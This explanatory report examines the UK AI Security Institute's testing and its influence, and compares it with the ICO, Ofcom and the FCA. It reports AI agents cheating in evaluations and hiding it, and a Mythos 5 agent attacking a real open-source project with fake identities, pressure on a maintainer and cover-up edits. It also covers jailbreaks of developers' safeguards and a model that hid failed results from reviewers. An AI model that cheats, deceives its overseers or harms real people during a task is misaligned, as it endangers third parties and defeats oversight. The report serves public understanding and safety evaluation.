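Models also distort results by cheating. In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had checked in its cyber tests sometimes tried to cheat. Some searched the internet for a solution, some attacked computers outside the exercise, and others probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that how a developer trains a model matters more than its capability.

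When researchers questioned the models afterwards, their answers did not reliably disclose the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often left out the cheating too. AISI had to exclude GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from that part of the study because OpenAI had not given it full access to their reasoning.

AISI uses another AI model to search the records for cheating and has people check the transcripts behind its published capability results. As far as it knows, no successful cheating has inflated those results. The checking takes time, and the institute warned that fast releases could prevent outside testers from doing it properly.

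In one case in the study, testers had set up a cyber task wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service on the open internet in an attempt to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert. AISI said the attempt caused no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems. It published this account on 21 July, and four days later agents in another of its cyber tests began to act against real people.

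### The July 2026 incident

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare an old cyber range with a new one. As was standard in its cyber tests, the developers' cyber filters were off and the agents had access to the open internet, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testers investigated and found that the agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, states that the institute ended every run and isolated the machines involved within an hour of the alert. But the activity had begun on 25 July, so it had gone unnoticed for up to three days.

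AISI reviewed the records and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people will install. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent had mistaken two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets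 because of coincidental matches in names and internet records.

One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found these messages and used what it had left behind.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It acknowledged that several attempts had nearly succeeded, and that people's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had stopped them.

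AISI had given all the agents internet access, so none of them broke out of a test environment. The incident is therefore less alarming as evidence about models' ability to escape, though more embarrassing for the testers.

### What AISI admitted and changed

The institute accepted much of the blame. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. The agents had no instruction to leave real people alone, because testers had not thought that models with alignment training needed one. AISI also had no system designed to monitor these tests as they ran.

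Some of the tasks were also faulty. In a number of runs, the instructions misled the agent into believing that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended limits. A nearly impossible task may push a model towards more extreme methods, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had all the information they needed.

The institute had seen several of these conditions before. In the case it described on 21 July, an unsolvable task and an internet connection had led a model to act outside the test. AISI had responded by making its own systems more secure, but this did not protect other people on the internet from its agents.

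The incident was probably not a publicity stunt to show off how powerful the developers' new models were, though Out-Law notes that some commentators suspected one. AISI has no model to sell, and it disclosed its own mistakes in the report. GitHub also confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service, and helped to remove what they had left behind and to warn the users they had contacted. OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported similar behaviour in their own tests during the previous month, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

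AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised not to resume them until it had tightened control of internet access, added real-time monitoring, and reviewed how it designs tests and the environments they run in. It also began checking old evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, and planned an independent review with METR.

On 1 October AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had made the three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing. Agents no longer get internet access by default, and testers have to justify granting it. The new monitoring should flag or block forbidden actions during a test. Some of the work remained unfinished.

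The pause lasted about two months and overlapped with the White House's request to hold models back. Even with full access throughout September, the institute would have had to postpone its riskiest tests until it had made them safe. A frontier regulator that ran such tests itself would face the same hazard, and a legal right to demand models would not reduce it.

### Whether the model knew its targets were real

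One explanation for what Mythos 5 did in the incident is that it treated the whole world as part of the exercise, which would make its actions more like a mistake than an attack.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations at AISI. The model often reasoned that the people it targeted were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5.

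Telling the model more clearly that real people were involved did little to stop its attacks. AISI's researchers repeatedly edited the summary the model worked from to make clear that its target was a real person unconnected with the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. In its own experiments, Anthropic restarted the model from points in the original run. When restarted from the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026). In a separate test with added evidence that the developers were real people, it stopped in 5 per cent.

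This could be something like motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on. But AISI cautioned that the written reasoning may not have caused the behaviour and could instead have justified a plan the model was already following. Either way, a developer could not safely dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model had written that nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models "behave as expected".

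AISI also applied the lesson in its tests of new models. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The software maintainers in these tests were simulated, so nobody outside the institute was at risk.

OpenAI, by contrast, said its own alignment evaluations showed that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings may be right, because a model can break fewer rules in general and still be worse in one kind of situation. AISI also ran its test with the cyber filters off. OpenAI's result is probably the more useful guide for an ordinary customer, but a company that plans to let Astra work unsupervised on hard security problems with internet access has more reason to worry about AISI's.

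## What the institute's findings have changed

AISI can tell a developer about a weakness, but the developer decides whether to fix it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both confirmed that AISI's testing helped them strengthen their safeguards. No developer is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a release on the institute's advice. AISI has visibly influenced governments, but how much is hard to measure because ministers hear similar warnings from many other people.

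### Fixes that developers confirm

The best-documented case is AISI's 2025 work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testing began in May, two months before the company released ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and three months before GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. It also let them read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations for danger, which helped them find weaknesses faster.

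AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI says some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how it enforced its policies, and some to further training for its classifiers. For example, AISI found settings that let malicious content into or out of the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI corrected them. The company does not say whether every report led to a fix.

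AISI also judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end, when its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and set off many warnings while developing one. OpenAI had switched off its system for banning accounts so that AISI could keep working. A real attacker who set off that many warnings would probably have been banned before finding one. Repeated attacks on the improved system are better evidence than a list of patched flaws, because they show whether the repairs made the next attack harder.

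Anthropic gives a similar account of its constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations for attempts to get round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4. Testers could get past the early versions by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the text. Anthropic patched that weakness and improved its detection of requests that testers had disguised with ciphers or swapped characters.

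One universal jailbreak encoded harmful conversations in a way that the classifiers missed. In response, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. This was probably more useful than several patches, since an attacker can often get past a patch by changing the attack slightly.

Anthropic credits the two institutes jointly and does not say which of them found each weakness. OpenAI reports their findings separately, and the fastest fix it describes was for two flaws that CAISI, the American institute, found in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI combined the flaws with another attack to take control of a user's session, which worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

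### Claims without a developer's confirmation

AISI and ministers claim more than the companies have confirmed. Beaumont (2025), AISI's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", and that it had helped fix critical ones. The departmental annual report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite gives a similar total.

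The number is plausible. OpenAI alone confirms more than a dozen reports, and Anthropic describes several types of attack without giving a total. But neither company has published a list, so outsiders can't count the repairs. Vulnerabilities can also range in importance from a wrong setting to a flaw that forces a company to redesign its safeguards.

Beaumont also says that testers identified 62,000 vulnerabilities by attacking AI agents in an exercise with the security company Gray Swan. That total probably counts successful attacks, many of which would have exploited the same weakness. He does not say how many led to a fix.

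Developers do not always report in later system cards whether they fixed the problems AISI found. In June 2026 Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 included AISI's description of a partial jailbreak. The company promised to keep improving the safeguards with AISI's help but did not report a fix. It released the model anyway, and a week later a member of the House of Lords used the case to argue that AISI needed legal powers.

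### The dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were one model with two levels of safeguards, as were the later 5.1 versions. Fable 5's classifiers passed most questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, while vetted partners could use Mythos 5 for cyber defence without the cyber safeguards.

Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), part of Parliament's official record, covers a House of Lords exchange on 16 June. A peer said AISI had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models before their launch, including weaknesses that could reveal how to make dangerous substances, "yet the model was released by Anthropic regardless". The peer asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. Anthropic had already suspended both models by then because of a US government order.

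Anthropic has confirmed in its own documents that AISI found a way round Fable 5's cyber safeguards before the launch. Anthropic had given the institute the final version, and within a few hours AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not yet make it complete long attacks reliably, and were still working on this when Anthropic released the model. AISI called the results interim and said they came from "a compressed testing window".

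The claim about dangerous substances has less support. The weaknesses AISI described in the system card concern hacking. The card's contents list includes AISI's tests of hacking ability, cyber safeguards, alignment and monitorability, but none of safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. AISI may have done such tests privately. The peer may also have confused AISI's findings with other reports. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, for example, describes a hacker who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch. The claim also doesn't fit Mythos 5 well, at least on hacking, because Anthropic had deliberately lifted the cyber safeguards for that model's vetted users.

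The minister confirmed in reply that AISI had tested both models before launch, and said the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise British companies on the risks. The minister did not say whether AISI had got round the safeguards or asked Anthropic to wait. When another peer asked whether ministers had pressed Anthropic about fixing a jailbreak, the minister replied in general terms that AISI had a "great relationship" with developers.

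### Whether Anthropic ignored the warning

Anthropic mentioned AISI's finding in both the launch announcement and the system card. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the institute had "made progress" towards a universal jailbreak. The company argued that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aimed to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough to detect and stop before anyone used them at scale. It had therefore set its classifiers to block many harmless requests too, and would keep records of all use for 30 days to help it spot new attacks.

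Anthropic also had more favourable evidence from a public competition that paid people to find jailbreaks. Competitors made about 100,000 attempts, which the company estimated took 1,000 hours, and found no universal jailbreak. But they were attacking similar safeguards on an older model, and could not automate their attacks as a well-equipped opponent might.

It would be unfair to say that Anthropic ignored AISI when it released Fable 5, but fairer to criticise the company for going ahead before the institute had finished testing. Anthropic expected the cyber classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but AISI had achieved a partial success in little more than two days. AISI warned that its timings did not measure how strong the safeguards were compared with those of other models, because its testers had first had to adapt their methods. But another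 week of testing might have shown whether Fable 5 met Anthropic's own standard. The company said it wanted to release the model both safely and quickly, and the extra week would have slowed the release.

Anthropic's later description of the testing was less complete. According to Quartz (2026), the company said that none of the testers before launch, including AISI, had found a universal jailbreak. The reported statement is consistent with the system card but does not mention that AISI had found a partial one.

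Anthropic strengthened Fable 5 before bringing it back on 1 July, but in response to a discovery by researchers at Amazon, not AISI. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software flaws that it should have refused to look for. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked this technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and CAISI tested the classifier. Anthropic also said that it still knew of no universal jailbreak, which suggests that AISI had not completed its own, although the model had been unavailable for most of the time since its launch.

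### Has AISI ever delayed a release?

Neither AISI nor any developer has publicly named a release that the institute's advice delayed or stopped. Beaumont did not include one among his ten achievements for 2025. When the peer asked about a power to delay launches, the minister gave no example of such a release, though one would have been a good argument for voluntary testing.

This silence does not prove that it has never happened. AISI gives much of its advice in private, and a company could delay a launch by a few days to fix a flaw without saying why. The institute has also never claimed that its job is to decide on releases. But the publicly known interruptions had other causes. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April because of its own fears about hacking, and American officials were responsible for the limited release of GPT-5.6 and the suspension of Fable 5.

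AISI can still affect a release without delaying it, if the developer fixes problems in time. Anthropic says outside testers' findings contribute to its launch decisions. Their influence depends partly on when testing starts. In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI prototypes two or three months before the products came out, which left time for several rounds of attacks and fixes. By the time AISI got the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic could hardly have made a major redesign without postponing the launch.

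Without early access, the institute loses even this chance, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out about Mythos 5.1. A guaranteed start date for testing could therefore make AISI's findings more useful, even if the developer still made the final decision.

### Advice to ministers and companies

A finding can also help people who have no control over the model. If AISI learns that a new model is good at breaking into poorly maintained networks, the government can tell companies to update their software before criminals get a similar model. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre have published joint guidance on preparing for such attacks. The minister told the Lords in June that basic precautions often make the new models less effective.

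Beaumont says the institute also ran exercises and briefings for national security agencies and other parts of government to help them plan for new AI capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. The value of this work is hard to judge from outside because, even if a good exercise saved days in a real emergency, the public would see only that officials had responded quickly.

Ministers value the information. In a Lords debate on AI legislation on 16 July 2026, a minister said AISI ensured that the government had "the best understanding of model capabilities as they advance" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That understanding had not led to a law on frontier models, and the bill the minister was promoting was about regulation for economic growth.

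AISI reaches other governments partly through the International AI Safety Report, for which it provides the secretariat. Independent experts write the report and are responsible for its conclusions, but they can use the test results AISI publishes. The report gives governments without their own testers a common account of the evidence, though particular government decisions are difficult to trace back to it.

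### The November letter and the G20

The clearest link between AISI's advice and a political announcement is the warning about human control in the November letter from de Zoete and Burnikell. Burnham quoted the warning to a parliamentary committee when he set out his aims for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20.

The four-page letter combined AISI's own findings with information from the companies. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the directors as saying there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They supported the warning with figures on how much AI research is already done by AI systems. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from less than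 1 per cent in February.

Those figures came from the companies, but AISI ran its own tests on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model hid failed results from reviewers. It also missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51 per cent when it could also read the written reasoning. Developers often use one AI model to check another, and a reviewer that misses more violations when it can read the reasoning is a poor safeguard, particularly if the reasoning persuades it that a violation was acceptable.

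On 2 December AISI published a technical report on its evidence that models are becoming harder to monitor. The report let readers examine part of the basis for the warning, which Burnham's quotation alone did not.

Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree what Faisal calls the "Manchester Compact". It would have four principles:

- **Control:** AI systems do only what people instruct, and people can intervene.
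- **Transparency:** developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification:** outside experts check what developers tell the public.
- **AI for good:** the technology serves purposes such as science and medicine.

The third would extend testing similar to AISI's existing work to other countries. The principles do not settle who would choose the outside experts, or what would happen if a developer refused to let them in.

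Burnham was already pursuing international standards before the letter. In a speech at the United Nations on 22 September, he committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems, according to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). He had other reasons to speak out in November. The Straits Times reports that he mentioned an attack on the work and pensions ministry that he said AI had assisted, and told the committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyber-attacks that month than in the previous six. The day before the date on AISI's letter, he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

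The letter probably affected how strongly Burnham put his case and gave him a source that was harder to dismiss than a company or a campaign group. AISI may have more influence on the details, because it is due to publish standards before the Miami meeting on 14 and 15 December, and these could shape which technical practices governments discuss first. In October the institute said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and wanted to help the industry develop good practice that could later become formal standards.

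It is too early to know whether other governments will agree. Britain will host the leaders' summit in November 2027, and Burnham told the committee that the world could not wait until then to act. Even a signed compact would change little at first unless developers followed it or governments passed laws to enforce it.

### Research and grants

AISI's scientific influence is easiest to trace when others use its methods. In February, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for attacking safeguards. Trajectory Labs, a private testing company, later spent roughly five days using it against safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The company got some answers to single harmful requests but found no universal jailbreak, and Anthropic included the result in the Fable 5 system card. Trajectory Labs was able to run a stronger test because of AISI's research, and Anthropic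 got information it could use before the launch.

Some of the institute's research also reaches people who don't test models. Its first paper in *Science* was a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. The institute and Anthropic also carried out what Beaumont describes as the largest study to date of backdoor data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data to make a model misbehave later. The study showed that a very small amount of corrupted data could be enough to cause this. Developers can use the finding to decide how carefully to check their data, though Beaumont gives no example of one that changed its practice.

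There is less evidence of what AISI's grants to outside researchers have achieved. Beaumont says its programmes attracted thousands of proposals, but that shows demand for the money, not its results. Research on how to control AI systems may take years to produce a usable technique. It would be a good sign if a developer adopted a method from a project that was unlikely to have been funded otherwise, because a grant adds less when a university or charity would have paid for the same work.

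### What would have happened without AISI

Even a confirmed fix does not show how much difference AISI made, because the company might have found the flaw itself or heard about it from someone else. OpenAI says it ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards. Those tests could have revealed some of the weaknesses that AISI reported, perhaps only a few weeks later.

Several organisations can also claim credit for the same improvement. NIST, the American standards agency to which CAISI belongs, described the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic as a result of CAISI's work in partnership with AISI. AISI credited both institutes when it welcomed the companies' accounts. These statements are compatible, but counting the fixes once for each institute would make the total too high.

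Developers and the institutes both have reasons to describe their cooperation as a success. Developers want customers to trust their products, and the institutes want governments to keep funding them. Neither has much reason to publish a list of reports that a company ignored.

The Fable 5 tests offer some evidence that AISI finds flaws that others miss. Its testers made progress towards a universal jailbreak within days, while about 1,000 hours of public attempts on similar safeguards produced nothing comparable. But the public had worse tools and less access. A fairer comparison would be to give AISI and a good private testing company the same access for the same number of days, then see which flaws only one of them found.

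A private log of every serious flaw would help even more. It could record who reported each flaw first, whether the developer already knew about it, when the developer fixed it and whether the fix survived another attack. If AISI reported 12 flaws and the developer already knew about ten, for example, AISI's main contribution would be two discoveries and some useful confirmation. Parliament could see the totals while the individual entries stayed private.

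AISI could also examine the models that developers released without its tests in autumn 2026 and record any serious weaknesses that those tests would have caught in time. If it found many, the loss of early access mattered, but if it found none, the developers' own testing was probably better than critics feared. The sample would be small, and the pause in AISI's riskiest cyber tests would complicate the comparison.

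The public does not know how many times AISI has advised a developer to delay a release, or how often the developer has done so. Developers may usually follow such advice, usually reject it, or never have received any.

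## How general regulators deal with AI, and how the institute's work differs

Several British regulators can demand a company's records, fine it and sometimes order it to stop what it is doing. AISI has none of these powers. But the regulators' powers come from laws on subjects such as personal data, online content and financial services, so each regulator can act on AI only where the AI involves the subject it regulates.

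### Why ministers keep point-of-use regulation

The 2023 white paper asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI in their own fields, but gave them no new powers. The principles were safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. Futurum Group's *UK AI Regulations Criticized* quotes a July 2023 description of the UK's approach by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group on data and AI, as "anchored in its existing, diffuse network of regulators and laws".

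Labour kept the policy when it came to power in 2024. In July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers would give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a minister, replied that "expert regulators" were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). She argued that well-designed regulation would help Britain adopt AI quickly, widely and safely. In October 2025 another minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, gave a similar answer when asked about binding functions for AISI. She pointed out that data protection, competition and equality law already apply to AI, according to Parallel Parliament.

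The ministers' case therefore rests on expertise and growth. A financial regulator can already recognise unfair treatment of a borrower, whether a person or a program made the decision. But both ministers spoke of "most" AI systems, so the most powerful models could still be treated differently.

Critics of tougher rules also fear that developers would release new models later in Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union. The EU has stricter AI laws, so its higher figure is consistent with the critics' concern, but the difference is small and could have other causes.

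### The Information Commissioner

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which applies when an organisation handles information about identifiable people. The ICO can order a company to hand over information, inspect its systems and tell it to stop using data unlawfully. It can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies can appeal to a tribunal.

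The ICO can look further back into a model's development than most general regulators can, because training data usually includes personal information. It is using this power in the case of Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on his social network, X, and as a separate service. Around the start of 2026, users were getting Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children.

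The ICO contacted X and xAI on 7 January, according to a law firm's note, RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X's data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026). On 3 February the ICO (2026) announced formal investigations into both companies. The investigations cover Grok's development as well as its use, including whether the companies built in adequate safeguards. Another law firm's note, Brabners' *ICO Ofcom investigations into Grok what they mean for AI regulation*, quotes a senior ICO official as saying the reports about Grok raised "deeply troubling questions". The ICO had announced no findings by late March, when RPC described the case.

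An earlier case did reach an outcome. In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap over My AI, a Snapchat chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to users' privacy, particularly children's. Snap carried out a more thorough assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case without a penalty. The threat of an order evidently got Snap to improve its assessment, but only after millions of people had access to the chatbot. The case was against Snap, which put the model in its app, rather than OpenAI, which built it.

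Foreign companies can dispute whether British law applies to them. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, more than £7.5 million for collecting pictures of people's faces from the internet. A tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies. A higher tribunal sided with the ICO two years later. OpenAI or Anthropic would find that defence harder to use, since both sell to British customers, but the case shows that an appeal can delay a penalty for years.

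### Ofcom's investigation of Grok on X

Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social networks and search engines to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

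Companies must also answer Ofcom's information requests accurately, completely and on time. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £30,000 for ignoring a request, on top of £700,000 for having no age checks.

In the Grok case, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. By 15 January, X had said that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but kept the investigation open, and the following week it sent X the first of several legally binding information requests.

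Ofcom also did some testing. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok for February and March. Its researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. Ofcom wanted to see what users could get from the live product, which AISI cannot learn from its tests with the safeguards off.

The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content despite moderation speed* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok was still generating sexualised images of people when prompted, even if the user said the subjects had not consented. Separately, Ofcom announced on 14 October that some accounts without a verified age could see pornography on X. X fixed the problem immediately, and Ofcom dropped the children's safety duties from the investigation without deciding whether X had broken them.

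The rest of the case remained open. After nine months, the investigation had led to a repair to the age checks but no ruling on the images that prompted the case. If Ofcom finds grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond before making a final decision. Ofcom argues that a fair process makes its final decisions more likely to survive a challenge. That is a good reason for care, but it doesn't help people whose pictures Grok alters in the meantime.

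### The Financial Conduct Authority

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has more influence over companies before anything goes wrong, because most financial firms need its permission to do business. It can demand records, require a firm to pay for an independent expert's review, restrict what the firm sells or withdraw its permission. The law sets no upper limit on the FCA's fines. A firm can challenge these decisions in a tribunal.

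So far the FCA has put much of its effort into helping firms use AI well. In December 2025 it named the first participants in AI Live Testing, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The regulator and a specialist contractor help these firms as they try out AI in real markets. As with AISI's work, firms volunteer, but the scheme examines particular financial products. A bank might learn whether its assistant gives customers misleading advice, but it would learn little about whether the underlying model could help someone hack the bank.

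The Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury in January 2026 for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It also complained that the Treasury was not using its power to put important technology suppliers under the financial regulators' supervision. If many banks came to depend on one developer's model, the Treasury could use this power on that developer. But the power is meant to keep financial services running, so it would be a poor basis for controlling a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

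### The same image from a different app

If someone asks Grok on X to undress a woman in a photograph, Ofcom can investigate how X assessed and managed that risk, because X lets people share content with each other. Ofcom may have no power to investigate how the standalone Grok service made the same image.

Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act broadly covers services where users share content, search services and services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside the Act if it only talks to one user at a time, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Even where the Act covers a chatbot, it does not cover everything the chatbot produces. Ofcom said it therefore could not investigate standalone Grok's creation of illegal images, though it was considering whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography.

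Other laws partly fill the gap. The ICO can act because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. But criminal law mainly applies to the person who types the request, whereas the Online Safety Act makes a company responsible for the design of its service.

### The power in the Crime and Policing Act

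Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives ministers a power to close this gap. They can amend the Online Safety Act by regulations, without a new Act, to reduce the risks to people in Britain from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or assist "priority offences". The Online Safety Act's list of these offences includes terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse.

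The regulations could make AI companies assess and reduce these risks, report child abuse material and pay fees to Ofcom. Ofcom could get the same powers to demand information and impose fines that it has over social networks. Ministers could exempt some types of service or set a threshold below which the duties don't apply. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) adds that the rules could cover a foreign service if people in Britain can use it and it poses a material risk of significant harm to them. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

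Ministers had not used the power by mid-October, according to Rough. On 8 December the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) opened a seven-week consultation on how to use it. The consultation is about how to close the gap, not whether to, according to the Reuters report *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says the proposals cover image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament later that year. In the meantime, they must report on their progress by the end of 2026, as the Act requires if no draft regulations are ready.

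The power could bring Ofcom somewhat closer to regulating frontier models. Social networks already have to reassess the risk of illegal content before making a significant change to their service. If the regulations copied that duty, a company might have to assess a new model before putting it into its chatbot. But the Act defines an AI service as an internet service, so a model that a developer uses only internally would almost certainly not be covered. Ofcom also gets no power to license models or approve their release.

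### How the work compares

| | ICO | Ofcom | FCA | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Data protection law | Online Safety Act 2023 | Financial services law | No Act; agreements with developers |
| **What it examines** | Handling of personal data, including in training | Online services and their safety measures | Financial firms and products | Models and their safeguards |
| **When** | During development and use | Mostly once a service is available | Before and during a firm's use of AI | Before and after a model's release |
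| **Technical depth** | Company records and inspections | Company records and tests of the live service | Company records, expert reviews and voluntary trials | Direct tests, sometimes with safeguards off |
| **Power to demand information** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Remedy** | Orders; fines up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | Orders; fines up to £18 million or 10% of revenue; court-ordered blocking | Unlimited fines; restrictions; loss of permission | Advice to developers and ministers |
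| **Publicity** | Announces major cases and penalties | Announces investigations and outcomes | Publishes penalties; much supervision is private | Publishes selected results |
| **Right of appeal** | Tribunal | Tribunal | Tribunal | None, as it makes no binding decisions |

AISI can work quickly partly because it doesn't have to follow legal procedure. It can test a model for a few days and warn the developer the afternoon it finishes, because the warning imposes no obligation. A regulator that wants to impose a fine has to gather evidence that will survive an appeal. But a public report from AISI can damage a developer's reputation, and a developer that thinks the test was unfair cannot appeal to a tribunal.

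### A harm that falls between them

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, AISI found a partial jailbreak that got the model to answer questions about exploiting software flaws. This jailbreak could have led to a harm that the general regulators could not easily have prevented.

Suppose a criminal had found the same jailbreak after the launch and used the answers to break into a British hospital's computers. The ICO could have investigated whether the hospital had protected its patients' records properly, and perhaps fined it. It would have had little basis for a case against Anthropic unless the company had mishandled personal data. If the victim had been a bank, the FCA could have questioned it about its defences. In either case, the police could have pursued the criminal.

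Ofcom would have struggled too, even with regulations under the new power. The Online Safety Act's list of priority offences includes fraud but not hacking offences. The regulations might therefore help if the criminal had used the model to steal money by deception, but they would be an awkward way to control a model's general ability to attack computers.

None of these regulators could have ordered Anthropic to fix the weakness before the launch, and none is publicly known to have had AISI's result. AISI itself had no power to order anything.

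### Whether regulators have the staff and powers

Ofcom's statement about standalone Grok is unusually strong evidence of a missing power, because regulators rarely announce that they cannot investigate something. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found wider problems after taking evidence from regulators, technology companies and the AI minister. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded that the law was "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate the many regulators that deal with AI. It also found that powerful developers could too easily pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems. A hospital or employer may then be responsible for a fault that it cannot find or repair.

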